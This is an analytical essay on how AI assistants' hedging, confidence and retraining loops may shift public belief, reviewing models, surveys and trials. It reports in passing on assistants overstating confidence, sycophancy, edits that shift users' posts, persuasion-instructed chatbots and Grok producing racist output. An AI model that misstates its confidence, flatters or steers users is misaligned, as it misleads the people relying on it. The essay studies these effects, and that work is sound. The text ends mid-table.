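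That result concerns guarantees, so a rapidly retrained AI could still improve learning in many actual societies. The test is also demanding, because when the majority is twice the size of the minority, the proof covers ranges that include societies where links within groups are more than 40 times as likely as links between them. The authors say the result does not depend on segregation that strong. A company can also measure who uses its assistant, so it need not prepare for every possible pattern of reliance.

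Training weights can do harm at any speed. In the same two-to-one society, if the groups rely on the AI equally, giving the majority more than 80% of the training weight always widens the learning gap, and more segregation widens it further. Favouring the minority doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the AI only a little, doing so helps at moderate levels of segregation but overcorrects at low levels and does harm at high ones.

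Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several local ones. Suppose one group of people has first-hand knowledge of hospitals and another has first-hand knowledge of jobs. Each local AI covers one topic and trains only on the group that knows it, and that group relies on the AI more than the other group does. People then learn more about both topics than they would with no AI. If a global AI with one set of training weights replaces the local ones, learning gets worse on at least one topic, because weights that suit hospitals give the hospital group too much influence on jobs.

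The result of this comparison depends largely on its assumptions. It assumes that uninformed people start with a belief of 0 when the truth is 1, so giving their views any weight is an error, and that each local AI already trains on the right group. On a contested question, people disagree about who is well informed. One assistant trained on employers' views of the minimum wage and another trained on trade unions' views might reinforce two opposing beliefs.

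### When the wording differs from the belief

The model tracks beliefs but does not represent expressed confidence separately. In the model, people receive exactly the number the AI has computed, whereas a real assistant might word a conclusion it holds with 70% confidence so that it conveys 80%.

Suppose that in the worked case both people start at 0.70 and the training weights are equal, so the AI introduces no error in its computed belief, but its wording always conveys 0.10 more than that belief. People's belief rises to 0.72 in the next round. The AI then retrains on this higher belief and overstates it too. After a few rounds, belief is climbing by about 1.4 percentage points per round, and it continues until it approaches certainty. An assistant that always conveyed 0.10 too little would push belief down at the same rate.

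Belief drifts this far only because people in the model give no continuing weight to their original evidence. If they gave it a weight of 20% in every round, belief would level off at 0.78. So even a constant error in wording can have a cumulative effect, and the size of that effect depends largely on how much independent evidence people keep using.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model confidence. One AI and its users estimate an unknown quantity. Each keeps taking new measurements and holds an estimate and a *precision*, which is higher the surer they are. The AI learns from the users' estimates and the users learn from the AI's, but both treat what they hear as independent evidence. *Lock-in* occurs when a group becomes confident in a false belief and can no longer correct it.

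Qiu and colleagues prove that this happens when:

number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.1 means treating someone's belief as a tenth as precise as they think it is. With 100 users, lock-in therefore occurs if both kinds of trust are above 0.1. At 0.11, each trip around the loop multiplies the confidence people inherited from earlier rounds by 1.21, so after 50 trips it has grown nearly 14,000-fold. New measurements add only a steady amount each round, so they soon have little effect and errors in the earliest measurements persist. Below the threshold, the inherited confidence fades and beliefs converge on the truth.

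If an AI with a billion users adds up their evidence as if each user were a separate source, any trust at all could lead to lock-in. If the AI averaged their beliefs instead, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, its trust in each user would be one divided by the number of users, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than everything they had observed themselves. That is plausible for subjects they know little about, but much less so for their own work or neighbourhood. Qiu and colleagues also note that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users work against lock-in.

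### Simulated publics and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The authority read everyone's opinion on one of four contested topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, and sent back a summary, which the simulated people took as expert opinion. On every topic, the group ended up near one extreme. Some individual statements became more hedged or moderate during the simulations, and how often this happened depended on the language model.

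The simulation involved no retraining and no new evidence. Its extreme results may also come more from the model than from the feedback loop. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports 764 experiments in which language models exchanged opinions on eight topics. The models usually reached a consensus, but which consensus they reached appeared to depend on the topic and the model's biases. Real people might reach a different one or keep disagreeing.

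Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT's models through a website. They measured how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Over the year, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

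This is weak evidence for a retraining loop, because people may have used the new versions for different tasks, and a narrower range of topics does not mean that anyone's beliefs changed. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. They suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### How a hedge could pass through the loop

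An assistant can remove hedges from people's writing as well as from its own answers. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education. The user clicks a button to improve the post, and the assistant turns it into a call to embrace AI's potential to transform education for every student. The new post makes the user seem enthusiastic to readers, and a model later trained on it would learn from the enthusiastic version.

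The example is invented, but the researchers tested the general effect. They asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while keeping the original voice and meaning. The edits still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance in favour of gun control and against atheism. The main analysis of improved posts included only edits that kept the writer's side of the issue, so it measured how strongly a post seemed to take that side. However, automatic classifiers scored the posts, and the scoring did not include a count of hedges.

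Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated a network of about 80,000 Twitter users who kept some attachment to their initial opinions. When 60% of them used one model to edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias that a single round of editing introduced. This was the largest multiple in the settings they tried, and the total shift could still be small if the initial bias was small. The average moved further when people held their initial opinions less firmly.

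For an assistant's hedges to feed back into later models, people would have to adopt the assistant's level of confidence and express it in their own writing, and later models would have to learn it from that writing. Li and colleagues found evidence of the first step when participants' self-confidence moved towards an AI's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an AI's certainty as "socially contagious" based on such results, but Li's experiment tested only the step from AI to person. For the last step, Ulmer and colleagues found that models tended to use the confidence expressions that were common in human text. None of these studies tested the whole loop, so its existence is an inference.

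A rough calculation suggests when such a loop would matter. Suppose that people hedge 60% of the statements they write about a claim without an assistant's help, and that each new assistant hedges as often as its training text does. Some of that text repeats the previous assistant's statements, but either drops 30% of the hedges or adds a hedge to 30% of the plain statements. The table shows how often assistants would eventually hedge.

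| Share of training text that repeats an assistant | If repetition loses hedges | If repetition adds hedges |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 58% | 61% |
| 20% | 56% | 63% |
| 50% | 46% | 69% |
| 80% | 27% | 82% |

The first row uses the earlier estimate of the share of American news articles written by AI. That estimate leaves out people who repeat an assistant's answer in their own words, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the loop has little effect until assistants' answers make up a large part of what people write about a subject. That could happen sooner for a new or obscure claim than for the minimum wage, which people had written a lot about before AI assistants existed.

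Developers can also interrupt this loop. Phan and colleagues' results suggest that a company could restore lost hedges in its next assistant with little training. But the company can't do the same for people who have already become too sure, or for what they have published.

### When people stop finding things out

The loop does less damage when people keep adding text not written by an assistant. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured this by training a simple word-prediction model on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then training each new version on text generated by the previous one. After 12 generations, the training text kept only 20% of its original rare words. It kept 49% when human text made up 10% of each generation's training data, and 75% when human text made up 30%. Keeping all the earlier training text prevented the loss entirely.

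If unusual caveats disappear the way rare words do, a warning that a study covered only fast-food restaurants would be lost before the claim it qualifies, and later answers would sound more certain than the evidence allows. Le did not test caveats. Companies can protect them by keeping older text, but that text goes out of date. In a second experiment, in which facts changed between generations, the models gave more outdated answers when the facts changed faster, so someone has to keep checking what is currently true.

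People have less reason to find things out for themselves when they can ask an assistant. Le draws on *Rogers' paradox*, a result from research on how cultures evolve. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, so it spreads until copiers do no better than learners. If the effort of finding something out cancels out 30% of the benefit of a right answer, copying spreads until copies are right only 70% of the time, and the population is then no better off than if nobody had copied. People can avoid this outcome if they check what they copy and learn for themselves when it fails.

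In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) distinguish general knowledge, such as how diseases work, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult diagnosis gains both, and some of the general knowledge reaches other doctors. If an AI gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has much less reason to make that effort. Each decision may improve, but the profession learns less from it.

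Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, summarise the mechanism in a simplified equation:

next period's general knowledge = (1 − δ) × current general knowledge + λ × effort

Here δ is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date and λ is how much each unit of effort adds. If effort falls by a quarter and stays there, general knowledge eventually falls by a quarter too. But people with less general knowledge gain less from studying a particular case, so effort may fall again. In the full model, if effort responds strongly enough to incentives and the AI is accurate enough, this cycle continues until no general knowledge is left.

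The danger in this model comes from accurate advice, so better calibration would not remove it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that deliberately making the AI's advice less precise, which they call *garbling*, can preserve people's reasons to learn. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the paper describes a temporary moratorium on such AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Pooling human knowledge more effectively also makes collapse less likely and always leaves people better off.

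An honest hedge might preserve some of the same effort without making the answer worse, since hedges led some of Kim and colleagues' participants to search the internet. It is uncertain whether such searches would add to public knowledge, because someone who checks an answer privately may never write down what they learned.

Kallel and El Louadi object that the collapse depends on how sharply people reduce their effort as AI improves, and that nobody has measured this. They cite a study which found that questions on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or they may have moved the same reasoning into private chats. People may also put the time they save into harder problems and add more to public knowledge than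 before.

They also object to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues mention AI's role in designing new proteins, and an extension of their model allows AI to generate new knowledge without human effort. Some general knowledge then survives even in the worst case, though people can still end up with much less of it than before.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Real societies include experienced people who teach, write and correct others for reasons that have little to do with their own next decision. Even a few of them would keep adding to general knowledge after everyone else had stopped, so it could not fall to zero. Economists who study the minimum wage for a living are like this, and they will probably carry on however good AI advice becomes. The risk may be greater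 for local or obscure questions that nobody is paid to investigate.

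## Whether public belief has already moved

AI assistants may already have changed how firmly the public believes some things, but the main studies cannot show whether they have. Studies that follow real beliefs over time rarely record who asked an assistant. Experiments control what people read, but they measure only the participants' beliefs, usually within minutes of reading.

### What would count as evidence

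Evidence that assistants have shifted public belief would be a change in the strength or spread of a belief that follows a change in assistants' wording and that events and other media cannot explain. Growing concern about teenagers and social media since 2022 would not be enough evidence, because newspapers, schools and parents have discussed the subject throughout that time.

An update to an assistant could provide a better test. Suppose an update raises the confidence the assistant conveys in one claim from 70% to 90% but leaves its wording on a similar claim unchanged. Researchers ask the same people, before and after the update, how likely each claim is. The figures below are invented.

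| Group | Claim with new wording | Claim with unchanged wording |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the assistant | 60% to 67% | 60% to 62% |
| Everyone else | 58% to 61% | 58% to 59% |

On the first claim, users moved 7 points and other people moved 3, perhaps because of the news, a difference of 4. On the second claim, users moved 1 point more than other people even though the wording had not changed. Subtracting that 1 point from the 4 leaves an estimated effect of 3 points for the new wording. The simple averaging model gives the same result if half of the users asked about the claim and w is 0.3 (0.5 × 0.3 × 20). The estimate would be too low if users repeated the assistant's answer to their friends, since both groups would then move.

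The effect is harder to detect in the public as a whole. If 13% of people ask about the claim, the same change in wording raises the national average by 0.8 points. If people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, two separate surveys would need about 10,000 respondents each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The surveys would also have to ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, and researchers would need a dated record of the assistant's answers.

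In 2026, the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024 (Novak, 2026, *Just 16% of Americans Believe AI Will Positively Impact Society*). But a single comparison of users' and non-users' beliefs would reveal little about AI's influence. Users are younger on average, for example, so they would probably hold different views even if chatbots didn't exist.

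### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Spiro, who found highly correlated forecasting errors in three AI models, also looked for signs that such errors had spread to people. The forecasting website Metaculus suits this purpose because its users state probabilities, which show how strongly they believe something as well as which side they take.

Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023. The community forecast is a median that gives recent predictions more weight. He then asked the three models the same questions and found that the community had moved towards their answers, with a correlation of 0.20 between the community's movement and the direction of the models' answers.

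That could happen without any AI influence. As news arrives, forecasters move towards the eventual outcome, and models trained later tend to give answers close to that outcome too. Spiro therefore estimated both pulls together:

change in forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' answer − earlier forecast)

The community had moved about 6% of the way towards the truth (β₁ = 0.061, clearly above zero). The estimated influence specific to AI was 0.023 (β₂, 95% confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), which is compatible with either no AI influence or a modest amount.

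In the averaging model, β₂ is roughly u × w, where u is the share of people who ask an assistant and w is how far they move toward its answer. If 40% of the forecasters had consulted an AI and moved 30% of the way to its answer, β₂ would be 0.12, which the results rule out. If only 13% had done so, β₂ would be 0.039, which is consistent with the results. This is only a rough guide, because a median can stay the same when a minority of forecasters change their predictions.

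The study had about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. It would have had an 80% chance only if the true value of β₂ were at least 0.063. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough to detect the smaller effect, but the standard error he reports implies that about 1,300 would be needed.

An effect like this would also be hard to find on Metaculus, because its forecasters have track records to protect and learn whether they were right. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, such feedback weakened the AI's influence on people's confidence. The forecasters as a group were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. These protections don't apply to someone asking an assistant a passing question about the minimum wage.

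The timing makes the test even harder. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when people could have used only its original version, but Spiro compared it with answers from later models that he queried in 2025. He also didn't compare the results with an earlier period. If forecasts had moved towards the models' answers just as much in the winter before ChatGPT, even a significant β₂ would not have been evidence of AI influence.

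Spiro found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts either (p = 0.94). But each of those forecasts already combines many people's predictions, so individual forecasters could have come to agree more closely without changing that variance.

In another test, Spiro sorted 259 questions by subject and compared the models' average errors with the forecasters'. A positive error means overestimating how often events would happen. If the forecasters had absorbed the models' habits, their pattern of errors should have become more like the models' after ChatGPT's launch.

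| Subject | Forecasters' error before launch (percentage points) | Forecasters' error after launch | Models' error | Number of questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +25.0 | −8.1 | +24.9 | 16 and 8 |
| Society | +13.3 | +2.7 | +16.7 | 31 and 15 |
| Health | −1.6 | +16.8 | +12.1 | 34 and 6 |
| Economics | +0.1 | +1.7 | +7.9 | 20 and 11 |
| Geopolitics | +6.8 | −6.5 | +7.4 | 90 and 19 |

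Instead, the correlation between the models' errors and the forecasters' fell from 0.87 before the launch to −0.28 afterwards. Spiro concludes that the models learned existing human biases from their training text. If he is right, the danger is that an assistant will confirm a mistake that a colleague might have challenged. He also suggests that forecasters, many of whom know technology well, may have noticed that the models were overconfident about technology and corrected for this.

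Five subjects are too few to support much of this. Excluding the technology questions lowers the earlier correlation from 0.87 to 0.55, and the later one depends partly on six health questions. The change between the two periods was not statistically significant (p = 0.92). The method may also have inflated the earlier correlation. The models' averages seem to combine both periods, and about three-quarters of the questions come from the earlier one, so the models and the earlier forecasters were mostly scored against the same events. Because errors depend on outcomes, this would make their errors look alike.

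### Trials on political knowledge

Randomised trials can separate the effect of AI from the effect of events, because every group is exposed to the same news. Luettgau and colleagues, who surveyed British voters and estimated political use of chatbots at about 13%, also ran trials with 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Each person then researched two of these topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated all the statements again. The two topics they had not researched were the comparison.

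Researching the statements increased belief in the true ones and reduced belief in the false ones, with an estimated combined effect of 0.26. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02. People who used a chatbot finished 6% to 10% sooner.

The trial is weaker evidence that chatbots and search are equally effective. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible, and the interval around their estimate ran from −0.09 to 0.13. They took this as support for equivalence because the interval contained the whole negligible range. Equivalence normally requires the interval to fall entirely within that range, and this one extended past both ends. Chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective.

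In a second trial, with 1,711 people, some participants used GPT-4o instructed either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned, compared with ordinary GPT-4o.

Participants in the first trial also became more progressive on the topics they researched, by about the same amount with either tool. A survey that found chatbot users moving to the left could therefore be measuring the effect of reading about politics with any tool. Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that doing research changed participants' trust in institutions, experts or the media.

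These results are reassuring about misinformation, but they show little about the effect of expressed confidence. The researchers did not vary how sure the chatbots sounded, and their seven-point agreement scale does not separate which side people take from how strongly they hold their view. They also report a measure they call "extremism change", but it counts people who crossed the middle of the scale, so it would miss someone whose existing view had become stronger. The comparison is also dated because many search results now include AI summaries, so a repeat of the trial would partly compare one AI source with another.

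In the same survey, people who had used a chatbot for political information were about evenly divided on whether it had affected their perspective, and 40% reported some influence on their voting intentions, mostly encouragement to vote. People can report only the influence they notice, and few would notice that they had become more certain because a chatbot left out a word like "might".

### History summaries and inflation advice

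AI can also shift opinion through what it emphasises. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Participants read either Wikipedia's summaries or accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to write normally, with a liberal framing or with a conservative framing, and then gave their opinions on related modern issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

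| Summary | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The ordinary summaries moved opinion by an average of 0.10 points on the scale. This effect was significant for all participants combined, but not for liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The liberal framing moved all three groups, while the conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives.

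Karell told Dolan that he expects summaries of famous events would have had no effect, because people already have firm views of them (*Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, 2026). He also thinks small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, though the experiment did not test this. If he is right on both points, assistants may be shaping opinion mainly on subjects that pollsters seldom ask about.

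The experiment shows that GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's led to different opinions, but not which gave the fairer account. It also assigned people a text to read, whereas the British participants who used search engines chose their own sources. That choice may be why AI and search had such similar effects on political views in the British study.

*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026), a newer trial, measured uncertainty directly. In July 2026, the researchers surveyed about 4,000 Americans online about inflation. They randomly assigned participants to learn the recent inflation rate, to talk to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, to do both, or to do neither. The conversation left people's uncertainty about inflation and their explanations of its causes largely unchanged.

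Talking to the AI did change participants' behaviour, however. They mostly asked about their household budgets, the AI generally recommended spending less, and this advice altered how their expectations affected both planned and actual spending. An assistant can therefore influence behaviour with little effect on the beliefs that a survey would measure. The trial is weaker evidence about what happens when people ask an AI whether a claim is true, since few participants seem to have done this.

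### The argument that assistants pull opinion together

In 2026 several writers argued that assistants will bring public opinion closer to expert views and make people agree more with one another. The philosopher Dan Williams argued this in his March essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. He says that social media shifted influence from experts to everyone else, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns some of it to experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

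Williams built on Matthews's *Pro-social media*. *Pro-social media* distinguishes between media that make people's views of the world diverge and media that make them converge. The printing press made views diverge by letting readers compare texts and see where they conflicted. American television news had the opposite effect. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts, and the networks had little reason to differ.

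Matthews expects assistants to work like the networks, because companies train them on similar text and they treat everyone much the same until a user supplies context. His main example is Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI. After an immigration agent shot and killed a driver in Minneapolis, users of Musk's social media platform X asked Grok whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of Musk's followers. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

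Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, adds that ordinary users get more accurate answers because AI companies' most important customers are businesses, such as law firms and banks, that need accuracy. Kotran also cites a Pew finding that 42% of American adults use chatbots to search for information.

The journalist John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the argument in the *Financial Times* on 28 March 2026. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies the source of his data as the Cooperative Election Study, a large American political survey. As James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), describes the method, Burn-Murdoch had language models play users and gave half of them opinions taken from survey data. These simulated users discussed politics with the leading assistants. He then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average, with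 80% of the weight on their original position and 20% on the assistant's response. The results suggested that assistants nudge people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones.

This is the averaging model with w set at 0.2, so the formula itself produces much of the convergence. Suppose one user thinks a claim 20% likely and another thinks it 80% likely, and an assistant conveys 55% to both. They end up at 27% and 75%, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to 48. It would shrink to 48 whatever the assistant conveyed, provided that it gave both users the same answer. The simulation can show how much confidence the assistants convey and how much their answers vary with the user, but not that real people change their beliefs.

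### Objections to the argument

Rosen-Birch objects mainly to the 20% weight, which Burn-Murdoch took from a study in *Science*. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, nearly 77,000 people in that study discussed more than 700 political topics with 19 models. Rosen-Birch points out that those models had instructions to persuade, and that the study does not support a uniform 20% shift among people who just ask a question.

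Twenty per cent may still be about right for the immediate effect. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, an ordinary chatbot closed about 21% of the gap between real people with opposite leanings, though mostly on tasks unrelated to contested public questions.

The use of simulated users is a further weakness. Rosen-Birch notes that language models tend to be agreeable and seek consensus, so they may be persuaded when a person would not be. Guan's results point to a different problem. Models that played participants in a study of religious belief hardly reacted to an answer that had made real people less sure.

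Sycophancy could also prevent convergence, and Matthews says this possibility gives him the most pause. He suspects that severe cases affect a minority of users, after very long conversations. The milder sycophancy that Botas and colleagues measured in conversations with leading models would slow convergence but not stop it.

A more basic problem is that a move towards the middle can have two causes. An assistant may correct extreme views with good evidence, or it may hedge so much that everyone becomes less sure. Suppose experts regard a claim as settled, but an assistant conveys only 50% confidence in it. If users give the assistant's view the same 20% weight, a well-informed user at 95% falls to 86% and a doubter at 20% rises to 26%. A count of extreme opinions would record this as moderation, although the well-informed user is now further from the evidence. To tell the two causes apart,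 researchers would have to compare people's confidence in each claim with what the evidence warrants.

Even accurate summaries of expert opinion will sometimes spread errors, because experts are sometimes wrong. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Williams accepts this, and also that diversity of thought may fall. Television news shows how a shared source can narrow debate. In 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Matthews notes that a few years later Smith could have said the same things without trouble. Sourati (2026) warns that models may similarly make unusual ways of writing and reasoning less visible.

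In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) predicts that AI will weaken experts' authority. He gives the example of Didier Raoult, a French scientist who declared with complete confidence that the drug hydroxychloroquine was a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his credentials. Page and Williams could both be right, because if people can ask an assistant what the rest of a field thinks, a single confident expert may lose influence while the consensus gains it. That depends on assistants reporting disagreement among experts accurately.

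The pull towards expert opinion also lasts only as long as a company wants it to. As Shu and colleagues recount, Grok produced racist and antisemitic material in 2025 after xAI changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims. Users noticed that change at once, but they would be less likely to notice a slight change in emphasis or confidence. The chatbots in the *Science* study also persuaded people by filling their arguments with factual claims, and this worked whether or not the claims were accurate.

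Williams himself expects AI to matter only at the margin, and less than ordinary political forces, according to Hvylya's *Anti-social media*. An effect that small would be hard to see in national polls, but a sudden change to one assistant could make it easier to find. In the 2026 Pew survey, 8% of American adults used Grok. A study that interviewed the same 10,000 Americans before and after a change to Grok's wording would include about 800 Grok users, enough to detect an average shift of about 2 points among them relative to everyone else. Researchers would have to keep following people who stopped using Grok because of the change, since dropping them would make the remaining users look more persuaded than they were.

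## Weighing too much hedging against too little

A company that trains its assistant to hedge more will prevent some overstatements and cause some understatements, so it has to decide which mistake does more harm. That depends on why people disagree about a question.

Over-hedging usually does more harm than overconfidence on questions that experts regard as settled. If the evidence warrants 99% confidence that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella does not cause autism, an assistant can overstate that confidence by only 1 point but understate it by much more. Parents who are unsure may put off the vaccination. Measles can spread once fewer than about 95% of people are immune, so a small number of hesitant families can make an outbreak possible.

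Hedging also leaves more influence to people who express no doubt. Suppose a mother is 60% sure that the vaccine does not cause autism. She asks an assistant, then reads a campaigner's web page that conveys only 5% confidence in the same claim, and moves 30% of the way towards each in turn. If the assistant conveys 98% confidence, she ends up 51% sure. If it conveys 75%, she ends up 47% sure and leans towards the campaigner's view.

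Under-hedging can also do harm on matters that experts consider settled, because experts are occasionally wrong about them. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found evidence that a bacterium was responsible, and most doctors took about a decade to accept it. If an assistant had told every medical student that the acid theory was certain, even fewer might have thought the question worth investigating.

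On open questions, such as how the minimum wage affects employment, hedging too little is usually worse than hedging too much. If an assistant states flatly that a large increase destroys many jobs and later studies find otherwise, millions of people will have learned the same error. Governments may also have been slower to pay for those studies because the question seemed settled. When an update reverses the claim, people may trust the assistant less, perhaps on other subjects too.

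But governments must set a minimum wage or decide not to have one, even when the evidence is weak. If an assistant says only that economists disagree, it leaves out whatever the studies do show, for example about whether small rises are less risky than large ones. Exaggerated doubt also tends to favour existing policy, because people who feel unsure often prefer to wait.

Questions of value carry a different risk. An assistant that presents a verdict on abortion as fact could move many people towards one side without giving them a reason, while one that avoids the subject leaves users with the arguments they already knew. Hedging can also favour a side. Phan and colleagues point out that a caveat may be defensible in any single answer even if the assistant adds such caveats mainly for one side. Individual users are unlikely to notice this pattern because it is visible only across many answers.

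### What a rare confident mistake costs

Suppose the evidence warrants 90% confidence in a claim, which means odds of 9 to 1. One assistant states 75% (3 to 1) and another states 98.8% (81 to 1). Measured in log odds, the first conveys half the strength of the evidence and the second conveys twice its strength. Two common measures disagree about which assistant does worse. With q as the warranted confidence and p as the stated confidence, they are:

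squared error = (q − p)²

logarithmic loss = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

| Measure | Assistant that states 75% | Assistant that states 98.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0225 | 0.0077 |
| Logarithmic loss | 0.072 | 0.127 |

Each figure is the assistant's average extra penalty compared with stating 90%. The over-hedging assistant does worse under squared error, and the under-hedging one does worse under logarithmic loss.

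The difference comes from the one claim in ten that turns out false. Under squared error, the penalty for a false claim is 0.56 for the first assistant and 0.98 for the second, and it can't exceed 1. Under logarithmic loss, the penalties are 1.39 and 4.41. Logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so an assistant that states 100% confidence and is wrong even once has an infinite loss.

The more suitable measure depends on the decisions people make with the answers. If acting on a false claim is four times as bad as failing to act on a true one, a sensible person acts when the claim is more than 80% likely. Someone who believes the first assistant's 75% will fail to act when they should. If acting on a false claim is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%, and someone who believes the second assistant's 98.8% will act when they shouldn't.

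Squared error treats all thresholds between 0% and 100% as equally common. Logarithmic loss gives more weight to extreme ones, so that a threshold of 95% counts about five times as much as one of 50%. Squared error therefore suits a mixture of ordinary choices, such as whether to try a new study technique. Logarithmic loss fits better when a mistake could be disastrous, such as stopping a prescribed medicine.

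The number of users also matters, because the total harm can grow faster than the number of people misled. Hospitals can probably cope if a thousand doctors each make a different confident mistake, but they may not be able to if one assistant gives a million people the same bad medical advice in the same week. This is a reason to penalise confident mistakes more heavily in a widely used assistant. But needless hedging can also do disproportionate harm at scale. If it leads a million people to postpone vaccinations, those delays are much more dangerous together than in isolation.

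### Calibration as the standard

A calibrated assistant would state 90% in this example and avoid both penalties. Users could then apply their own thresholds for acting. A company that made its assistant sound less sure to be safe would in effect choose one threshold for everyone, including users for whom failing to act is the greater danger.

An honest answer can leave sceptics too doubtful if they don't fully adopt the assistant's confidence, but exaggeration cannot solve this. In the simple averaging model, a user who starts at 60% and moves 40% of the way towards the assistant's confidence reaches only 72% when the assistant conveys 90%. To bring that user to 90%, the assistant would have to convey 135%, which is impossible. Conveying 100% would bring them only to 76%, and it would mislead users who take the assistant at its word.

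Calibration is also a weak standard if researchers measure it only across all subjects together. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in 500 claims about settled matters, 99% of which are true, and in 500 claims about open ones, 81% of which are true. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 claims are true, so the assistant looks perfectly calibrated, yet it over-hedges by 9 points on settled matters and under-hedges by 9 points on open ones. Researchers would have to test each kind of question separately, which is slow for open ones.

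Users of the same assistant would still share errors even if it were calibrated on every subject. If it states 90% confidence in each of 100 claims, about ten will be false, and its users will tend to believe the same ten. Calibration makes them less sure of those ten than they would otherwise be, which makes the errors easier to correct, but it doesn't reveal which ten are wrong. People who had asked different, independent advisers would have been misled about different claims and could have corrected one another.

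Calibration can't be measured on questions of value, because nobody can count how many of an assistant's moral verdicts turned out true. Researchers have proposed other standards for these questions, including ones based on whether people on both sides approve of an answer or on how people change their minds when they deliberate.

### Answers that both sides approve of

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer by how people on opposing sides rate it. An answer lies on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer would win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the frontier requirement, a flat refusal could count as neutral just because it annoyed both sides equally.

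The researchers chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and the minimum wage, and took ten questions on each from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan. Five leading models answered each question in their usual way. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 US participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

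The table shows agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response," converted to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree) and averaged over all the issues.

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
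| Llama Maverick, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
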